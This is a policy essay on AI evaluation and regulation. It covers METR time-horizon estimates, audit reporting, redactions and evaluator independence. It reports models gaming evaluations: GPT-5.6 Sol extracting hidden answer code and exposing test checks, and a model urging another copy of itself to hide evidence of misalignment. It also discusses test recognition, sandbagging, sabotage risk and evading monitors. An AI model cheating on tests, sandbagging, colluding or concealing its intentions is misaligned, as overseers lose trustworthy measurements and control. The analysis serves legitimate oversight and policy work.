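The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

METR can estimate *h* well only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

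Suppose an evaluator has only five long tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and assumes that *b* is 1. A model that passes three of them has an estimated horizon of 24 hours, while one that passes four has an estimated horizon of 64 hours. If *b* is 2 instead, the estimate for the model with four passes drops to 32 hours. A model that passes all five could have any horizon above 16 hours. METR's real calculation uses all its tasks, so each one affects the result less, but it has the same problem near the top of its task range.

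METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Choices made after testing also matter more near the test's ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

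The obvious solution is to add harder tasks, which METR did in November 2026, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week on the new suite, though this figure is second-hand. But the full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

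Another group of researchers nearly ran out of hard tasks much sooner than it expected. Its suite measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the group's median forecast was that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra has nearly exhausted the suite's tasks and puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

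An evaluator can tell that a test is too easy to measure a model's limit when the model passes most of the hardest tasks, or when the upper end of the confidence interval becomes very large. A statute could require evaluators to state before testing the range in which their test is reliable, and to report any result above it as a lower bound. The statute should also fund harder tasks well before evaluators need them. Timing even one person on a week-long task takes a week, so nobody can build a new suite in the month before a launch.

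### Successes that may not count

Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count the pass. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed what the hidden tests would check.

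METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes some of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

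METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. Because its own test had failed, METR had to rely partly on the developer's numbers, something outside evaluation is supposed to avoid.

Closing the loophole and running the affected tasks again would help more than choosing the scoring rule before the test, which wouldn't make the figure right. A law could automatically extend the evaluation when cheating passes a certain rate. It could also require evaluators to publish the result under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did, so that officials can see how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

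### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, and it sandbags when it deliberately does badly. An aware model may behave better than it would in real use, so awareness alone can spoil a test of behaviour. A capability test gives a false negative only if the model also sandbags, which it might do if it expected a high score to delay its release.

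Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a situation where the model understood that high scores could block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task. These scores show little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it recognised a test of its honesty, so the experiment can't show what it would have done if it had believed the threat was real.

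OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching, according to NPR. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such open misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to evade detection. So a clean result becomes harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. METR considers it impossible to rule out such evasion with a traditional pre-release test, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

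Evaluators have several ways to look for sandbagging, none of them conclusive. They can compare a model's scores with and without a reason to fail, or investigate why a new checkpoint does worse than an older one. They can fine-tune the model briefly on correct answers and see whether its score rises more than so little training should produce. They can also read its reasoning traces, but this works only if the traces reflect what the model is doing. Astra can do perhaps half an hour of human work without writing any reasoning, so a growing share of its thinking could leave no trace.

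Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) stressed the importance of tests that examine a model's internal workings. In May 2026, Apollo argued that evaluation awareness made access to those internal workings necessary. Evaluators need evidence beyond a model's written output if the model can control what it writes.

A law can give evaluators a right to the model's reasoning traces and require them to report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, although it can't stop this from happening. Developers should also have to disclose whether they trained the model against its reasoning traces, for example by penalising it for writing about bad intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training, because it would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

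### Leaked questions and broken ones

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers in training, or can look them up during the test. The model may then score high without working out the answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this usually causes a false alarm, which costs the developer money but doesn't endanger the public. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination could make an unsafe model look safe. A model trained on those exact requests might refuse all of them but comply with a new one from an attacker.

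OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or new tasks where they can, and to check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A statute shouldn't name a public benchmark as its test, because every developer would then have a reason to train on similar questions. A state institute could instead keep a set of questions secret, release it to evaluators for each test, and replace the questions regularly.

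Faulty tasks tend to cause false negatives. A task may have a wrong answer key, a missing file or no solution. Some tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face breach, were impossible, so even a perfect hacker who followed the rules would have scored only about 60–70%. A legal limit set at a score of 80% would therefore never have applied to anyone. Evaluators can find many of these faults by having a person solve the tasks first and by investigating every task that no model passes.

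Refusals can also produce a low score. If a model with its safeguards on declines 40 of 100 tasks, a score of 50% means it solved 50 of the 60 it attempted. The report should give the model's score both on all tasks and on the tasks it attempted.

### From the test to real use

Tests differ from real work in ways that usually make models look better. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The argument rests partly on differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, so the tasks involve less judgement than real work does. The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to use a limited resource efficiently, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes.

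In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. His analysis contains little from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data. METR's November update also supports the point. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

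But a regulator shouldn't discount every test score on this evidence. A criminal can try a thousand companies and rob the one with the weakest defences, whereas an office worker has to finish the task they are given. People can also supply the judgement a model lacks. AISI's simulated networks had no security team to respond, which made the attacks easier, but a real attacker might have more time and a better harness than AISI did.

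The best way to check a simulation is to compare it with what happens after release. Apollo Research recommends connecting test results to databases of incidents, so that governments can see which tests gave useful warnings and stop relying on those that didn't. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require would be a good place to start. A state could ask developers to say in each report which earlier test should have predicted the incident and what result it gave. Over a few years, this would show which false negatives matter most, but it would reveal much less about disasters too rare to appear in the database.

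### Making developers justify their assumptions

Many of these errors come from an assumption that nobody wrote down. Barnett and Thiergart, who would make developers publish and justify theirs, identify three for a model that already exists:

| Assumption | When people might misuse the model | When the model might act on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way it could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable, if they can find every route an attacker could, including a hostile state | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people don't |
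| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the real harm | Perhaps justifiable, with expert knowledge of attackers | No clear way to justify it |
| Evaluators got the model's best performance | Perhaps justifiable, if they have more access than the public, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training | No clear way, since they would have to get close to the model's true limit and it might be sandbagging |

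Claims about future models depend on seven assumptions. Three apply the assumptions above to future models and precursor capabilities. Two more are that the precursors appear first, and that they appear early enough to act on. The last two are that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking might be feasible if developers had to honestly report their data, methods and computing power. They point out that nobody yet has a track record of accurate forecasts, and that there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

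If a developer had used Astra's 62.7% to argue that the model was below some limit, this rule would have required it to state that the standard harness brought out Astra's best performance. A reviewer could then have asked for one run that preserved the model's reasoning, which would have disproved that statement.

The proposal puts the duty on developers, but evaluators make the same assumptions, so a drafter should apply it to both. The most likely failure is that everyone copies the same vague paragraph into every report. To prevent this, the law could require each justification to include a check that could have proved the assumption wrong, such as repeating the test with a second harness or a larger budget, or having a person solve the tasks. Reviewers would still have to decide how much justification is enough. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would require a very high probability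 that the assumptions hold.

### Whether the tests are good enough for law

Some argue, with a lot of evidence, that evaluations are too immature to carry legal weight. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from tests of AI models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. In 51.9% of the groups with results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Most of these results don't come from tests for dangerous capabilities, but those tests use similar methods. A law that treated such scores as proof of safety could give the public false confidence and give developers a defence after an accident.

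The opposite position is that an imperfect outside test is still better than an internal one that nobody checks. Internal tests can have all the same faults, and readers usually have no way to find out. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When they compared reports from developers and outsiders on the same tests, outsiders gave only 16.6% of the details needed to repeat them, but developers gave none, so the outsiders' work was easier to check.

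The outside harness for ARC-AGI-3 understated what OpenAI's model could do, and OpenAI, which wanted a high score, found the reason. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because a high score could delay a launch. The developer's knowledge of its model is valuable in both cases, and a law can require it to share that knowledge with an evaluator who has no reason to prefer a low score.

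METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can add even when measurement is difficult. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the point of speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

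The two conclusions don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different months and METR's estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure. But METR replaced the company's yes-or-no judgement with an estimate and a range. The public still can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this particularly frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

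The case for requiring outside tests is therefore stronger than the case for trusting a pass. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the evaluator can check the transcript for cheating and needs few assumptions to conclude that the model has that ability. If the model fails, the evaluator can conclude that it's harmless only by assuming that the harness, budget and tasks were adequate and that the model tried. Barnett and Thiergart would similarly run evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but wouldn't let developers use the results to argue that a model is safe. A statute could require safeguards as soon as a test demonstrates a dangerous ability, and accept a negative result only if it comes with its assumptions, its test conditions and an expiry date.

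## Reporting findings and protecting those who report them

A regulator can weigh a test's assumptions and conditions only if the evaluator has written them down, and published reports often leave them out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 reports on advanced models that developers and outside organisations published between 2023 and 2025. For each kind of information about the evaluation, a report got 2 points for full disclosure, 1 for a minimal mention and 0 for nothing. The average score was 0.86. Only seven reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as their access, computing power and time. Three disclosed details about the selection of evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None stated what would make its findings out of date.

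These grades measure disclosure rather than quality. A report whose writers admitted that nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for that item.

### What a report should contain

The audit card is a template that evaluators can fill in as a separate document or add to a developer's system card. Evaluators state who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, they also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

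Brundage and colleagues want the report to list anything the auditors left out and why. The reason matters because running out of time is innocent, but a developer's refusal to hand over records may not be. If a developer refuses without a good justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

For a hypothetical hacking test, the difference between a vague report and a usable one might look like this:

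| Item | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Cyber risk is low | The model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in under 25% of attempts |
| Version | The new model | The 3 March checkpoint with its cyber filters off; the developer plans to release a later one |
| Access | Extensive | Questions and answers, and reasoning traces; no fine-tuning; the developer refused to provide training records |
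| Effort | Thorough | Three people for 20 working days, two harnesses, 40 attempts |
| Result | Limited ability | 2 of 40 attempts succeeded |
| Uncertainty | More research needed | The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 17% |
| Not examined | Blank | Networks with active defenders; tricking employees; use inside the company |
| Independence | Independent experts | Donors paid; one tester left the developer in May |
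| Expiry | Blank | Any further training, or a new tool for the model |

An official who read only the vague version couldn't tell whether the evaluators had spent two days or two months on the test. The usable version also shows that the developer plans to release a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has tested.

Even a good report may be too technical for the people who have to act on it. Two of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, partly because they lack time and technical background. A one-page summary with the items in the table would help. Drafters will probably have to write this requirement themselves, since only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study called for reporting on evaluators' access and resources.

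### How much a reader can rely on an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The levels don't measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
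| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to the main systems; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across teams | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
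| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring; payment from someone other than the company | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records; checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

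At the lower levels, the auditor takes more on trust. Suppose a company claims that it tests every model before staff use it. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy and asks the people in charge. At AAL-2, the auditor also interviews engineers, examines a sample of release checklists and repeats some of the tests. At AAL-3, the auditor watches these decisions as they happen and checks the company's use of computing power for signs of an unlisted model. At AAL-4, the auditor allows for the possibility that the company has falsified those records.

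Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. A law requiring AAL-3 today would therefore require something nobody has shown they can deliver.

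The levels mostly describe protection against a careless or dishonest company. An honest company can still be wrong about its own model, and an auditor with full access could make the same mistake. A high level is therefore stronger evidence that the company followed its rules than that the model has no unexpected capabilities.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found weaknesses in the argument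 for it.

METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the same report, and it asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points. It used some of its own measurements of Claude models too, but relied heavily on Anthropic's documents and answers. METR graded the reasoning separately from its agreement with each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
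| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals that nobody intended | Sufficient | Yes |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |
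| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |

Grading a conclusion separately from the argument for it is useful because the conclusion can be right even if the argument is weak. A regulator told only that METR agreed with the conclusion would miss most of what METR found.

METR had two main objections. The first was that many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as tests, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed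 their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

Anthropic's private answers removed some of METR's concerns and raised others. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

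METR added that its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator that has to report before release won't have that evidence.

#### Drafts, redactions and a veto

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the earlier review, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Other evaluators should also publish both reviews, because readers who see only the final one can't tell what the developer fixed because an outsider objected.

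Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report. METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of information it was;
- whether its stated reasons were correct;
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's;
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements.

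METR found that publishing any of the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. METR also corrected some of the labels on the redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but one of those passages contained only commercially sensitive information. This kind of review is a good model for a legal rule because someone who has read the missing text tells the public whether it matters.

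METR's own review also needed Anthropic's approval. Under their confidentiality agreement, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, though a veto would have been noticeable because Anthropic had let METR tell people that a review was under way. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, and Anthropic accepted this for METR's embedded work in October.

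### Who reads what

The regulator should get the full report, because it can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, but only "in some cases" to regulators. In Illinois, the developer sends the state the redacted copy. Each additional full copy could leak, so the law could let officials read the sensitive parts on the developer's premises or on a secure government system.

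Sending the report only to the government would be a mistake, because governments suppress findings too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a two-day exercise for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The institute never published the results. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had withheld them to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A fixed deadline for a public version would make it harder for a company or a government to suppress a report.

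The public version should mark each redaction and give the reason for it, and evaluators should be free to object. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't reliably tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

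Evaluators also need direct access to the company's board. Otherwise a finding that threatens a launch has to pass through the executives who want to launch, and they may soften or delay it. Evaluators should be able to send the board the full report and speak to its members without management present.

### The dispute over publication

Developers have good reasons to want some control over what evaluators disclose. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company designs its models and later work for a competitor. Publishing details of a weak safeguard before the company has fixed it could also help attackers.

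The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a new model design might make a company's products better while making the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The company has reason to keep the design from competitors, but anyone judging whether the model is safe should know about it.

In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the companies were still seeking this control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish without it. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had apparently changed.

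Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, how much control the developer has depends on how "confidential" is defined.

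Developers can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood acknowledged editing the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of that feedback may have improved the report, but readers can't tell whether it did. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors and add context at set points, with their comments recorded and, where appropriate, published.

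OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, quoted by thezvi, has more detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

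Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives the company control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. A law that allowed such a rule should set a deadline for the company's answer and let Apollo take the engineer's statement to the regulator.

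### Confidentiality agreements, lawsuits and safe harbour

Some confidentiality is necessary, since no developer would open its records to someone who could publish all of them. But the law should make unenforceable any contract clause that stops an evaluator from telling the regulator about a serious danger or a breach of the law. The evaluator could still keep the developer's secrets from competitors.

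Agreements that evaluators signed in earlier jobs can also silence them. Many evaluators used to work for developers, and a non-disparagement clause in an evaluator's exit papers would bar them from criticising their former employer. OpenAI dropped these clauses from its standard exit papers in May 2024. It also released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). Legislators could void such clauses for anyone doing a legally required evaluation.

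A developer's terms of use may forbid uninvited testers of its public models from trying to get past the safeguards, even though testers have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers who feared that companies would sue them or close their accounts asked the companies for a legal "safe harbour", which protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which stops companies from locking them out. Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії* relayed the story from *The Washington Post*.

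Uninvited testers are valuable because they don't depend on the developer for access and may try things that hired evaluators don't. But legal protection for them needs limits, or criminals could claim it by posing as researchers. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours only for good-faith work that follows established practice, and warn against leaving a gap in liability. For example, the law could protect a tester who tells the developer about a flaw before publishing it and takes no customer data, while an evaluator who carelessly leaked an unreleased model would still be liable.

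A safe harbour doesn't stop a developer from refusing to invite a critical evaluator back. Such retaliation is hard to prove, so the law could require a developer to give the regulator its reasons if it drops an evaluator within a year of a critical report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them which records matter and what the documents leave out. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff called in three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher.

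Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR study the Hugging Face breach. The investigators were looking for the source of a 1 September news story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had made public, and denied firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved Signal, a messaging app some of the researchers had used with disappearing messages, but that their use of it wasn't the only reason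 for the dismissals.

All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and they say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

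Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since an outspoken employee can also break a confidentiality rule.

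Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make employees less willing to help evaluators. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC (2026) that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. This account is second-hand, and Balesni is in a dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

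The three researchers also wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

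OpenAI announced its four evaluation agreements on 16 November. All three researchers criticised them as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. According to thezvi, the agreements limit whom the evaluators can talk to and don't give them access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

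A law could give employees the clear rules the researchers asked for by requiring each developer to publish a short list of what staff may not tell an authorised evaluator. Staff could discuss anything else without asking permission. The developer would also have to provide a secure channel that its managers can't read, so that nobody needs to use a private app.

Developers could still fire someone who gave secrets to a competitor or a reporter. But if they dismissed an employee who had recently worked with an evaluator, they would have to give the employee written reasons and send the supporting evidence to the regulator. The regulator could then examine that evidence in confidence. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to do that in this case.

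## Deciding what follows from a result

A regulator can receive a full and honest report and still have no power to act on it. Under the US state laws, a bad finding has no automatic consequences. According to NPR, developers currently decide for themselves whether to add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone a release. Miranda Bogen, founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

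### What the law can attach to a result

A statute can give an evaluation five main effects, alone or in combination:

| Effect | Developer's incentive | Evaluator's incentive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Fix whatever would look bad in public, and word the summary carefully | Write clearly, but stay on good terms with the developer | Nobody with power acts on the report |
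| Duty to respond in writing | Have a plan ready, or at least a promise | Recommend specific fixes that it can check later | The same promise appears in every response |
| Extra safeguards | Build the safeguards before the test, or keep scores just under the trigger | Measure carefully near the trigger | A dangerous capability has no trigger |
| Hold on release | Bring evaluators in early, or hide and dispute bad results | Be very sure before reporting something that will stop a launch | The regulator approves everything to avoid delay, or nothing to avoid blame |
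| Liability benefit for passing | Look for the easiest pass | Offer easy passes to win clients | The pass protects the company after an accident that the test missed |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach, in which companies disclose their practices and public bodies verify them. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late rules leave people unprotected. Disclosure produces evidence for writing better rules later. It changes behaviour sooner only if some reader can penalise the developer for a bad result. A bank that reads about a weak safeguard can buy from a competitor, but the victims of a cyberattack usually aren't the developer's customers, so they have no business to withdraw.

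The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies heavily on written responses. This is the federal bill that took over the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act draft. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. After each report:

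- the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the recommended fixes;
- the verifier then has 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough;
- the developer has 30 days from the original report to send the government a summary that includes this opinion.

The signed opinion is useful because the government would see any vague promise alongside the verifier's judgement of it. But the penalties in this section of the bill are for failing to respond, and the bill leaves it to later regulations to define when a fix is compulsory.

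Under the bill, if an emergent capability invalidates the verifier's earlier conclusion, the verifier has 7 days to report this, and the developer then has 21 days to send the government its response. People could keep using the model during those four weeks. But the verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. The bill was still in committee in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

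Safeguards triggered by a test result can let a release go ahead. Barnett and Thiergart mention "red lines", where development must stop, and "yellow lines", where it may continue only with extreme caution. For example, once a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network, the law might allow only vetted security professionals to use it for hacking tasks. A developer that expects this result can build the restriction before the test and still launch on time. Since nobody can draw a line for a capability they haven't thought of, the statute also needs a general clause covering any dangerous capability that an evaluator demonstrates.

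#### Liability for developers and evaluators

Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that companies opt in to verification to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes liability exemptions for AI companies. He told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is to hold creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

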